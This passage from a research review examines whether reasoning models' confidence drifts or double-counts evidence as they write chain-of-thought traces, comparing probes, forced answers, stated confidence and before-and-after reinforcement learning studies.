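On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, the activation probe and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, but the model reading the text could not until later. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

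To measure this, the researchers compared how fast accuracy rose along the trace for the probe and for the text reader. In DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the text lagged less behind the probe on MMLU-Redux, probably because the questions were harder for them.

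On easy questions, the answer emerges gradually in the text even though the model has favoured it all along. The reporting hypothesis predicts this pattern. But the text reader recorded only whether the trace had settled on an answer, and going through four options in turn is not the same as expressing uncertainty. The study also did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that a reward created the gap.

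Explicit changes of mind followed the model's internal confidence more closely. Boppana and colleagues labelled the steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the activation probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Such steps made up 2.0% of the reasoning steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. In one trace about Python, the model first favoured an answer that fits Python 2, then noticed that the question was about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point as the text.

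The researchers conclude that these steps reflect genuine uncertainty. The difference supports this conclusion, but traces that were confident throughout still had one apparent change of mind in every 50 steps (a rate of 0.020). Most of these were reconsiderations, and backtracking was very rare.

The timing also varied by model and dataset. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, changes of mind in the text tended to come before the probe's prediction shifted. These patterns changed with the number of steps the researchers allowed between the two events, so they don't establish whether written doubt causes a change in credence or reflects one.

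### Credence after the answer has settled

Measuring a model's credence after every sentence shows whether re-checks keep raising it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave three open models mathematics, logic and science questions, forced an answer after each sentence, and recorded the model's probability for that answer.

Credence usually rose in a sudden jump rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest single-sentence rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. On average, this boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in gemma-4-26B, depending on the dataset, and 43% to 68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b. After that the answer did not change, although many later sentences began with hedges or introduced another check.

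If confidence jumps and then stays flat, that is evidence against continuing drift. If the digit problem followed this pattern, the model's credence in 15 would jump when it first finished the count and stay level through every re-check. The jump need not be an error, because completing a calculation can be strong evidence. Any overconfidence would come from giving that first result too much weight rather than from the re-checks.

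Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, and making the model answer again.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged when the numbers were before the boundary | Answer unchanged when the numbers were after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison favours that result. The traces with altered later numbers still contained the whole original derivation, while the others stopped at the boundary and had no intact copy. The later text also matters, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

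The selection of traces also limits the result. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and reasoning raised its probability for the right answer by at least 0.5. Some of the flatness may also come from the method, because a forced answer tends to repeat whatever the trace has just concluded, which leaves little room for a further rise. The model's stated confidence could still drift upward over the same sentences.

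Scalena and colleagues warn that later text might help the model judge its confidence, or might serve some purpose during training that a forced answer can't reveal.

Early settling also occurs when a model writes only a short trace. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned model Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write a few lines before its verdict. They tracked the difference between its log-probabilities for "yes" and "no". On average, this difference settled on the eventual verdict 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable, depending on the task. It also settled early on wrong verdicts, so it predicts the model's answer but not whether that answer is correct.

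### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Base models sometimes re-check their answers before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not create the habit. In their study of R1-Zero-like training, Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. They counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini identified it as such. Nearly all the base models reflected on some questions, and DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking". The most common phrases differed between model families, which the researchers attribute to differences in pretraining data.

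R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training probably strengthened an existing habit. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This comparison estimates the gap *s*₁ − *s*₀ for individual prompts, and it shows no consistent advantage for GRPO to reinforce. But it covers only the finished model. Reflective responses could have been more accurate earlier in training, and reflection could have become more common for that reason and persisted after the advantage disappeared.

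d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed reflection during training. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and examined over a million traces from successive checkpoints. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they looked for points where a model explicitly dropped one strategy for another. Only 6.3% of traces contained such a shift, and the share did not grow with training.

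Traces with a shift were also less often correct. On mathematics, the smallest Qwen model was right in 14% of traces with a shift and 33% of those without. Part of that gap arises because hard problems cause both shifts and errors. But when the researchers compared traces on the same problem at one sampling setting, those with a shift were still about 6 percentage points less likely to be right. A reward that favours whatever accompanies success would not be expected to make such shifts more common, which is consistent with the finding that they did not become more common. However, repeating a calculation without changing strategy would not count as a shift, so re-checks that only confirm an answer could have become more common without being detected.

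Reconsidering did help when the researchers prompted the models to do it. After each response, they asked the same model again with an added cue to wait and reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come from having another try, but the models could clearly benefit from reconsidering, which they seldom did on their own.

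*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that where a model pauses matters more than whether it pauses. Of the token choices that reinforcement learning changed, only 2.6% were opening and pause words (such as "Wait") or the prefix "Re", while 74.7% were ordinary content words. When the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's text by a fixed rule, accuracy fell; a pause in the wrong place can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

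### Reflection that improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reflection is more than an empty habit. The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts on six datasets, asking each model to state its confidence in one of ten bands. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The main tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which suggests a copying error. Without those two models, the count is 21 of 24.

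R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its ordinary counterpart both answered about 72% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly, so accuracy does not explain the difference in their calibration. The calibration error was 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.129 for the ordinary model, which chose one of the two highest confidence bands for more than 80% of its answers.

Stated confidence could also fall during a trace. In one example, the model gives the correct answer, Cleisthenes, whenever the researchers interrupt it. Its confidence rises when it cites a supporting fact, falls when it brings up Pericles as an alternative, and rises again when it rules him out. On the two factual datasets, the reasoning models' calibration steadily improved as the traces went on, while the ordinary models' calibration mostly showed no trend and sometimes got worse.

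#### Removing parts of the trace

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence level. They used GPT-4.1 to edit two of the versions. In one, it removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In the other, it removed every alternative and backtrack, leaving only the steps that led directly to the final answer. NonambigQA is another set of factual questions.

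| Version of the trace | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
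| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the traces harmed calibration most, although accuracy hardly changed. The edited traces supported only one answer, and the model accepted them as written. Its stated confidence therefore depends on whether the trace contains competing possibilities, which is evidence against the idea that all reflective text has no effect.

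Hedging phrases had a different effect. Without them the model became overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. The hedges seem to have lowered confidence in general without singling out the answers more likely to be wrong. Training that changes how often a model hedges could therefore shift its stated confidence even if its judgement of individual answers stayed the same.

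Yoon and colleagues also prompted three ordinary models with three example traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to make them reason in the same slow style. Calibration improved in all three. On TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 in GLM-4, from 0.135 to 0.091 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.118 to 0.096 in EXAONE-3.5. So the benefit does not require training with an outcome reward for reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had itself learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces.

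This doesn't show that repeating the same check helps. The editing removed alternatives and changes of direction from the traces, and both can bring in new considerations. When the researchers instead added "Wait," to the end of a trace to make the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve.

Confidence can also drift as calibration improves. On NonambigQA, the calibration error fell from 0.359 with no reasoning trace to 0.195 with the full trace. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence dropped from about 82% to 69% while accuracy rose by 3 points. This drop was drift towards accuracy, because an observer who knew the pattern could have predicted it. The drift came from initial confidence that was too high, which reasoning partly corrected.

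### Telling a ritual from a useful check

If reflection is a learned ritual, it would look the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Researchers could test for this in the digit problem by changing one step of the first count so that it gives 14, then letting the model continue. A useful check would often find the mistake, while a ritual would confirm 14 as readily as 15. Some models write checks that have no effect on their answers. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls such steps decorative and describes cases in which a model ignored its own written verification and gave a wrong answer.

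To connect the ritual with drift, the researchers would also need forced answers and stated confidence from before and after the check.

| Planted errors caught | Forced-answer credence after the check | Stated confidence after the check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rises as far as the catch rate warrants | Rises equally | Useful checking |
| Rarely | Flat | Flat | Idle text, with no drift |
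| Rarely | Flat | Rises | A ritual that distorts reporting |
| Rarely | Rises | Rises | Faulty updating, with repetition treated as evidence |

Researchers could find out whether the reward is responsible by running the same test on checkpoints from before and during reinforcement learning. If re-checks become more frequent but catch the same share of planted errors, training has made re-checking more common but no more useful. If stated confidence also rises more after each re-check than it did before training, training has added to the drift. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in their experiment, which is close to planting an error, but they forced the model to answer immediately, so it had no chance to check.

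## Errors in how models weigh their own reasoning

A model that grows more confident each time it repeats a check may be treating the repetition as evidence. That would be an error in updating, and it could occur whatever reward the developers used in training. But a reasoning trace usually adds no outside facts, so calling the change an error requires a standard for how much reasoning alone may change a model's confidence.

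### A standard for a reasoner with limited time

The martingale property comes from Bayesian reasoning, and an ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The digit problem contains everything needed to solve it, so an ideal Bayesian would give the answer 15 a credence of 1 before writing anything. Language models and people cannot do this. They learn something by finishing a calculation, so a change of credence during a trace is not in itself an error.

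*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners of this kind. It treats credences in mathematical statements as market prices, so if a statement has a credence of 0.60, a bet on it costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the statement is true. A reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computable procedure can do this. The standard concerns the long run and allows any finite number of exploitable mistakes, so a single bad trace does not violate it.

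The idea behind the criterion still gives a practical test for drift, which is whether a simple rule can predict how the model's credence will change. A model that has not calculated a distant digit of π should give a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7. After the calculation that credence will be 0 or 1, but no quick rule predicts which, and the average over many such digits stays near 0.1. In the counting example, a trader could buy the model's first answer at 60 cents, wait for the model to repeat its count, and sell at 95 cents, gaining 35 cents per question without doing any mathematics. The regression behind the Martingale Score is a slightly more complex rule of this type.

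A reasoner that knew about the rule could remove the profit by either starting at 95% or ignoring the repeated count. If its first answers are right 60% of the time, it should ignore the repeated count. A model is unlikely to discover this within one trace, because the pattern only appears across many questions. The correction would have to come from training, but a right-or-wrong reward gives no direct incentive to make it.

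### How one argument can count three times

The proposed mechanism starts with a slight lean towards one answer, perhaps because the question resembles others that had that answer. Each token of the model's reasoning depends on the text before it, so a trace that opens by favouring one answer tends to continue with considerations that favour it. The model then treats those considerations as if they came from an independent source, and its credence rises. Higher credence makes further supporting text more likely, and the cycle repeats.

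Bayes' rule in odds form shows the size of the error. Let *H* be the claim that 15 is right and *E* an argument for it:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of finding the argument if 15 is right divided by the chance of finding it if 15 is wrong. Suppose the ratio is 2 and the model starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

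| Times the model counts the argument | Odds on 15 | Credence in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

If the trace states the argument three times in different words, the right credence is still 75%. The model can restate an argument it already has just as easily whether 15 is right or wrong, so each restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

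Even 75% is too high if the lean affected which arguments the model wrote down. Suppose an attempt to find an argument for 15 succeeds 80% of the time if 15 is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. A model that tries up to three times, independently, and records only a success will find an argument 99.2% of the time if 15 is right and 78.4% of the time if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is only 1.27, so credence should rise from 60% to about 65%.

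Double counting does not always show up as drift. In the table, the model always argues for its leading answer. If it instead argues for 15 in 60% of traces and for 21, the only other candidate, in the other 40%, counting each argument three times takes credence in 15 to 92% in the first case and 16% in the second. Credence in 15 then averages 62%, so the error would be almost invisible in a test of the martingale property. Yet if 15 has a 60% chance of being right, the model's average confidence in its final answers is 89%, while only 52% of them are right. Comparing confidence with accuracy would reveal this error much more easily.

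Gradual double counting also requires the model to favour an answer early on. On a question that requires a long calculation, a model may have no useful guess until it finishes, which would fit the single jump in credence that Scalena and colleagues observed. Gradual double counting is more plausible for questions of recall or opinion, where a model can favour an answer immediately.

### What the lock-in proposition assumes

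Hiremath and Hiremath turn their account of early guesses into a formal proposition. It concerns the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may write before answering, and it states that confidence never falls on average as the budget grows, even when the chance of being right stays the same. They define the consistency of a trace as the share of its tokens that support the first guess:

$$C_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[R_i\in V_{h_0}]$$

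Here *h*₀ is the first guess, *R*ᵢ is the *i*-th token, and *V* is the set of tokens that support the guess. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that the guess never changes, that the chance of the next token supporting it never falls, and that confidence never decreases as consistency increases.

The proposition follows almost directly from its assumptions. A fixed guess means fixed accuracy, and if consistency grows and confidence rises with it, confidence grows too. The proposition assumes that models keep their first guess and take consistency as a sign of truth, but the dispute is about whether real models do these things.

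The remaining step also has a gap, because average confidence can fall while average consistency holds steady. Suppose each token has a 0.4 probability of supporting the guess, and the model is fully confident if at least half its tokens support the guess and has no confidence otherwise. This model satisfies all the assumptions, but its average confidence falls from 0.40 after one token to 0.35 after three and about 0.02 after 101. The step does hold if confidence is a linear function of consistency, but then average confidence stays constant in this example, so the assumptions also allow a model whose confidence does not drift.

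The same paper's experiment used 47 trap questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. Llama-3.1-8B answered them under four prompts, which ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work, and then stated its confidence. Each condition ran three times. The larger Llama-3.3-70B ran only without reasoning, so its results provide no evidence about the effect of a reasoning budget. The smaller model's mean confidence is its reported accuracy plus its reported confidence gap.

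| Reasoning prompt | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 |

With heavy reasoning, the model's confidence was 3 points higher than with no reasoning, and its accuracy was 28 points higher. It was therefore less overconfident, and its answers had clearly changed. Confidence had little room to rise in points, but measured as odds, which have no upper limit, confidence and accuracy both roughly tripled.

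Only the change from light to medium reasoning fits the prediction, since accuracy fell while confidence rose slightly. Hiremath and Hiremath estimate that each reasoning budget had about 40 to 50 usable responses, so the fall in accuracy amounts to about four answers. They also describe an error that the model made with full confidence both without reasoning and with light reasoning. Told that all A are B and all B are C, it concluded that all C are A.

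Only 574 of the 1,368 responses from the two models were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that discarding answers without a clear confidence figure may have removed the uncertain ones. The expected calibration errors they report for the smaller model, 0.015 to 0.104, must be wrong, because their formula cannot give a value below the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which is at least 0.245 here.

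### The same model with more reasoning

Experiments that hold a model's training fixed and vary its reasoning give better evidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* did this with four instruction-tuned models that answer questions about images, prompting each to answer either directly or after a chain of thought. As one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, worked through its chain of thought, the probability it gave its final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. If the model were weighing good evidence, the probability should have risen faster for right answers.

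Confidence tended to be lower when traces were longer, so length alone does not explain the rise in confidence. Repetition is a better explanation, because the model gave its final answer a higher probability when the trace mentioned it more often, even among wrong answers.

To test whether the mentions caused the rise, the researchers masked each mention of the answer in the trace and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They then measured how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The tests used OK-VQA, which requires general knowledge about images, and MathVista, which contains visual mathematics problems.

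| Text before the answer | Ranking score, OK-VQA | Ranking score, MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer restored nearly all the lost quality. On MathVista it restored much less, perhaps because hiding the answer also damages a calculation, or because the reasoning implies the answer without stating it. In a more extreme test, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about and answered the same MathVista question several times in one conversation. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, which the researchers attribute to commitment rather than greater accuracy.

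These results show that a model's text makes the conclusion stated in it more probable. This could happen even if the model doesn't treat the text as evidence that the conclusion is true, because an answer token tends to match the conclusion just stated in the trace.

Other measures from the same experiments did not become inflated in this way. Reasoning worsened the expected calibration error of the answer's token probability in 13 of 16 model-dataset pairings, that of a yes-or-no self-report in 6, and that of sampled confidence in none. The self-report prompt included the question, the image and the model's answer, but not the original reasoning trace. Sampled confidence compares separate traces, none of which contains the others. Both measures leave out the text that a model might count twice, so their better results are consistent with both double counting and sound updating.

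#### Deeper reasoning and stated confidence

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* measured o3-mini's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated confidence that their answers were correct, at low, medium and high reasoning levels. Calibration improved on average with deeper reasoning, although the paper concludes that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5% between the low and high levels.

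The pattern was the opposite on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy rose slightly with deeper reasoning, but calibration error rose much more. A model cannot recall a date it never learned by thinking longer, so much of the added text probably elaborates on a guess. In one example, a model had to name the year in which the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It reasoned from rough memories of their early careers and answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969.

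The researchers also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every reasoning level, calibration error rose from low to high reasoning by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because selecting persistent errors produces a similar rise in a perfect Bayesian. Suppose the Bayesian starts at 60% confidence and runs the earlier check, which agrees with a wrong answer half the time. Agreement raises its confidence to 73%. The wrong answers that remain are those where the check agreed, so confidence in them has risen by 13 points even though the Bayesian updated correctly.

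In a further experiment, each model read the trace from its first session in a fresh session and rated the answer. With a neutral instruction, the average calibration error rose slightly, so reading the trace again is not enough to expose its weaknesses. An instruction to look for flaws reduced the error for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but increased it for Claude. In the Serra example, confidence fell from 75% to 20%. The benefit of looking for flaws is harder to interpret, because any instruction that lowers confidence on every answer will improve an overconfident model's calibration.

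#### When further reflection lowers confidence

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* found that more reflection reduced overconfidence on tasks that ask for every valid solution, such as every valid course timetable or every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. The researchers compared stated confidence with recall, the share of valid solutions the model had found. When they stopped long traces after successive rounds of reflection, recall was higher and confidence was lower at the later stops. Each new solution is evidence that the earlier list was incomplete, so further reflection gave the model a reason for doubt, and it adjusted its confidence in the right direction.

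The same paper's comparison of short with long reasoning is less useful here. For two of the three model families, it compares different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so training differs as well as reasoning length. Only in the third family did the same model, Qwen3-8B, run in both modes.

Qwen3-8B remained badly overconfident even with long reasoning. On the timetabling task, a single trace found 10% of the solutions, with a calibration error of 77%. Combining the solutions from 32 separate traces, and weighting confidence by how often each solution appeared, raised recall to 50% and lowered the error to 64%, but used far more computation. The improvement fits the idea that separate traces add information that a single trace, conditioned on its own opening, does not reach.

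Reasoning text therefore has no fixed effect on confidence. Models can respond correctly when the text contains contrary evidence, as Yoon and colleagues' edited traces also suggest. If models double count their own reasoning, they should become overconfident when the text mostly restates or elaborates on a guess, and SimpleQA comes closest to that case.

### Trusting an answer because of who gave it

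The clearest evidence that models misjudge their own text comes from an experiment that did not use long reasoning traces. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six instruction-tuned models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the researchers inserted each of the four options one at a time, so the model had not chosen most of the answers presented as its own.

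The three measures of confidence were the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's own turn.

| Test | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
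| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The first four rows are averages over the six open models. A tendency to flatter users would have produced the opposite result, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

A model that is usually right can reasonably place some extra confidence in an answer because it gave that answer. But here the model judging the answer has the same knowledge as the model that supposedly gave it, and can already apply that knowledge to the question. Treating the answer as additional support therefore counts the same knowledge twice.

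Average calibration was worse on every test and measure when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. The multiple-choice test exaggerates the effect because three of every four inserted answers were wrong by design. The percentage prompts also differed slightly: they used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which could account for part of the gap in the percentage results.

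Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats an answer as more reliable when it generated the answer itself, as if it would have answered differently had it been unsure. They tested this on answers, and a long reasoning trace might have a different effect. If the same bias applies to reasoning, moving a trace unchanged from the model's turn into the user's message should lower the model's confidence.

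### Violations that fade

In the repeated-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues, the average probabilities soon levelled off. If a model counted every piece of its own text as fresh evidence, its beliefs might instead keep moving for as long as it wrote. The result is therefore evidence against a fault that pushes beliefs steadily in one direction, at least when the added text consists only of answers.

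It does not rule out double counting, because individual sequences can settle on different answers and leave the average almost unchanged, as in the example with the answers 15 and 21.

A model can also settle on beliefs that are less accurate than its first ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but the answer it gave most often over a long sequence was right 50% of the time. Adding five independently sampled answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%.

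The instructions may have caused some of the initial shift. They included a sample output with a mix of answer letters, which could have encouraged the models to vary their answers. Kim and colleagues maintain that the models used the sample only as a guide to the format.

### Fixed training is not absent training

Almost all the models in these experiments had already gone through post-training. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning shows how that model responds to its own text, but not whether it would respond the same way after pretraining alone.

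Post-training changes confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models with the corresponding base models, using the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU. With the same prompt and no chat format, the instruction-tuned version had a higher calibration error in every pair, by 13 points on average. Adding the chat format increased the error by another 2.7 points. For Gemma 3 4B, tuning alone raised the error from 0.06 to 0.38.

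Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, studied three more matched pairs and found that instruction tuning raised confidence in answers with little change in accuracy. It also made a model's explanations more similar across samples. If arguments within a trace also become more similar, a model that treats them as independent will make a larger error, so post-training could worsen double counting even without changing how the model updates.

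These comparisons do not show that post-training created the double counting. They measure how confident a model is in an answer, not how its confidence changes as it reads its own reasoning. They also do not show that a reward is the cause, since post-training has several stages.

The objection is stronger against the experiment on who gave the answer. Post-training gives a chat model its own turn in a conversation, a role that a base model lacks by default. The chat model's extra trust in that turn is an error of inference, but post-training may well have introduced it. By contrast, every language model generates text based on earlier text, with or without post-training. It is uncertain whether a base model also treats that earlier text as evidence that an answer is true.

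Researchers could test this by giving a base model and its post-trained versions two versions of the same trace, one with an argument stated once and one with it restated in three different ways, and asking each model how likely the answer is to be right. In the earlier numerical example, credence should be 75% in both cases. If the restatements raised it to 92% in the base model, the post-trained versions would have inherited the fault. Reinforcement learning would have created the fault if credence rose that far only after that training.

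## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning causes drift, a model's confidence should drift more after that training than before it. Few studies have tested this directly. Most studies measure confidence only in the final answer, and many start from a model that has already had some reinforcement learning.

### Base models that answer directly

The largest comparison, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), covers over 650 combinations of model, task and response style. It tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The models answered mathematics questions from GSM8K and the mostly harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or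 a chain of thought, and gave five examples in that style.

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's sampled confidence. They counted the model as correct on a question if the largest group had the right answer.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. On math problems, base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. With a chain of thought, they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 but underconfident on GSM8K.

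Underconfidence can arise because a model's wrong traces reach different answers. Suppose 60% of the traces on each question reach the right answer, while the other 40% are spread across many wrong ones. The right answer gets the most votes on every question, so accuracy is 100%, but sampled confidence is 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and a further version trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The comparison isolates the effect of one training stage, but DPO learns from preferences, so the result may not carry over to GRPO with an outcome reward.

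#### Why text prediction can calibrate whole answers

The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose resembles the rescaling argument by Kalai and colleagues, applied to the meaning of an answer. Suppose that whenever a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, that answer is right 60% of the time. The model could scale down every wording of the answer by a common factor until their total is 60%. The expected cross-entropy loss would then change by

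$$0.6\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.4\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx-0.023$$

The loss falls, so training can still improve the model. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its most probable answers exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers the loss. They then assume, plausibly but without proof, that pretraining finds every such improvement that the model can easily learn.

Whether the adjustment is easy depends on what the model can foresee. It writes one token at a time, so it has to shift the total by changing the probabilities of single tokens. Let *g* be the probability that a response will end in the favourite answer if it continues with a given token. To scale that answer by a factor λ, the model must multiply the token's probability by an amount proportional to

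$$1+(\lambda-1)\,g$$

Lowering 70% to 60% requires a λ of about 0.64. A token that leads to the favourite answer 90% of the time then gets a factor of 0.68, and one that leads there 20% of the time gets 0.93. A model can make this change only if it can estimate *g*, the probability that a token leads to the favourite answer. It can probably do this when asked for the capital of France, but usually not before a long calculation, because it has not yet worked out the result.

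The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly. It neither predicts nor rules out calibration after a long chain of thought or in models trained on rewards.

To test the role of foresight, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models whose adapters predicted this most accurately were also the best calibrated. The test pooled all three response styles, so the difference between direct answers and chains of thought may account for much of the correlation.

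#### What sampled confidence misses

Sampled confidence is the value of *g* for the favourite answer before the trace begins. This kind of probability cannot drift, so comparing it across models cannot show whether credence moves predictably within a trace.

Sampled confidence can also give the opposite impression from a measurement at the end of a trace. The model whose traces reach the right answer 60% of the time has a sampled confidence of 60%, but its voted answer is always right, so it looks underconfident by 40 points. If a researcher forces an answer after one complete trace, the model will almost always repeat that trace's conclusion. Its confidence is then near 100%, but a single trace is right only 60% of the time, so the model looks overconfident by about 40 points. Underconfidence in base models that reason is therefore not evidence that their credence stays level along the trace.

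### Stated confidence along a training lineage

The cleanest before-and-after comparisons of reinforcement learning use stated confidence. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason, answer and give a confidence percentage. Two of the models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Other developers had then used reinforcement learning to train the 14B model further on code, producing DeepCoder-14B, and the 32B model on mathematics, producing Skywork-OR1-32B.

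Calibration error fell after reinforcement learning in all 12 comparisons, across two model pairs and six benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves self-assessment, but calibration error can also fall if a model keeps stating the same confidence and gets more answers right. Adding their reported accuracy and calibration error gives a rough check on whether confidence changed, because mean confidence cannot exceed that sum and equals it if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The table shows the sum for the four reasoning benchmarks, including SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from many disciplines) and the logic puzzles in LiveBench.

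| Pair | Benchmark | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Sum, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 46.7% → 57.7% | 0.342 → 0.222 | 80.9% → 79.9% |
| 14B | GPQA Diamond | 54.0% → 56.1% | 0.244 → 0.225 | 78.4% → 78.6% |
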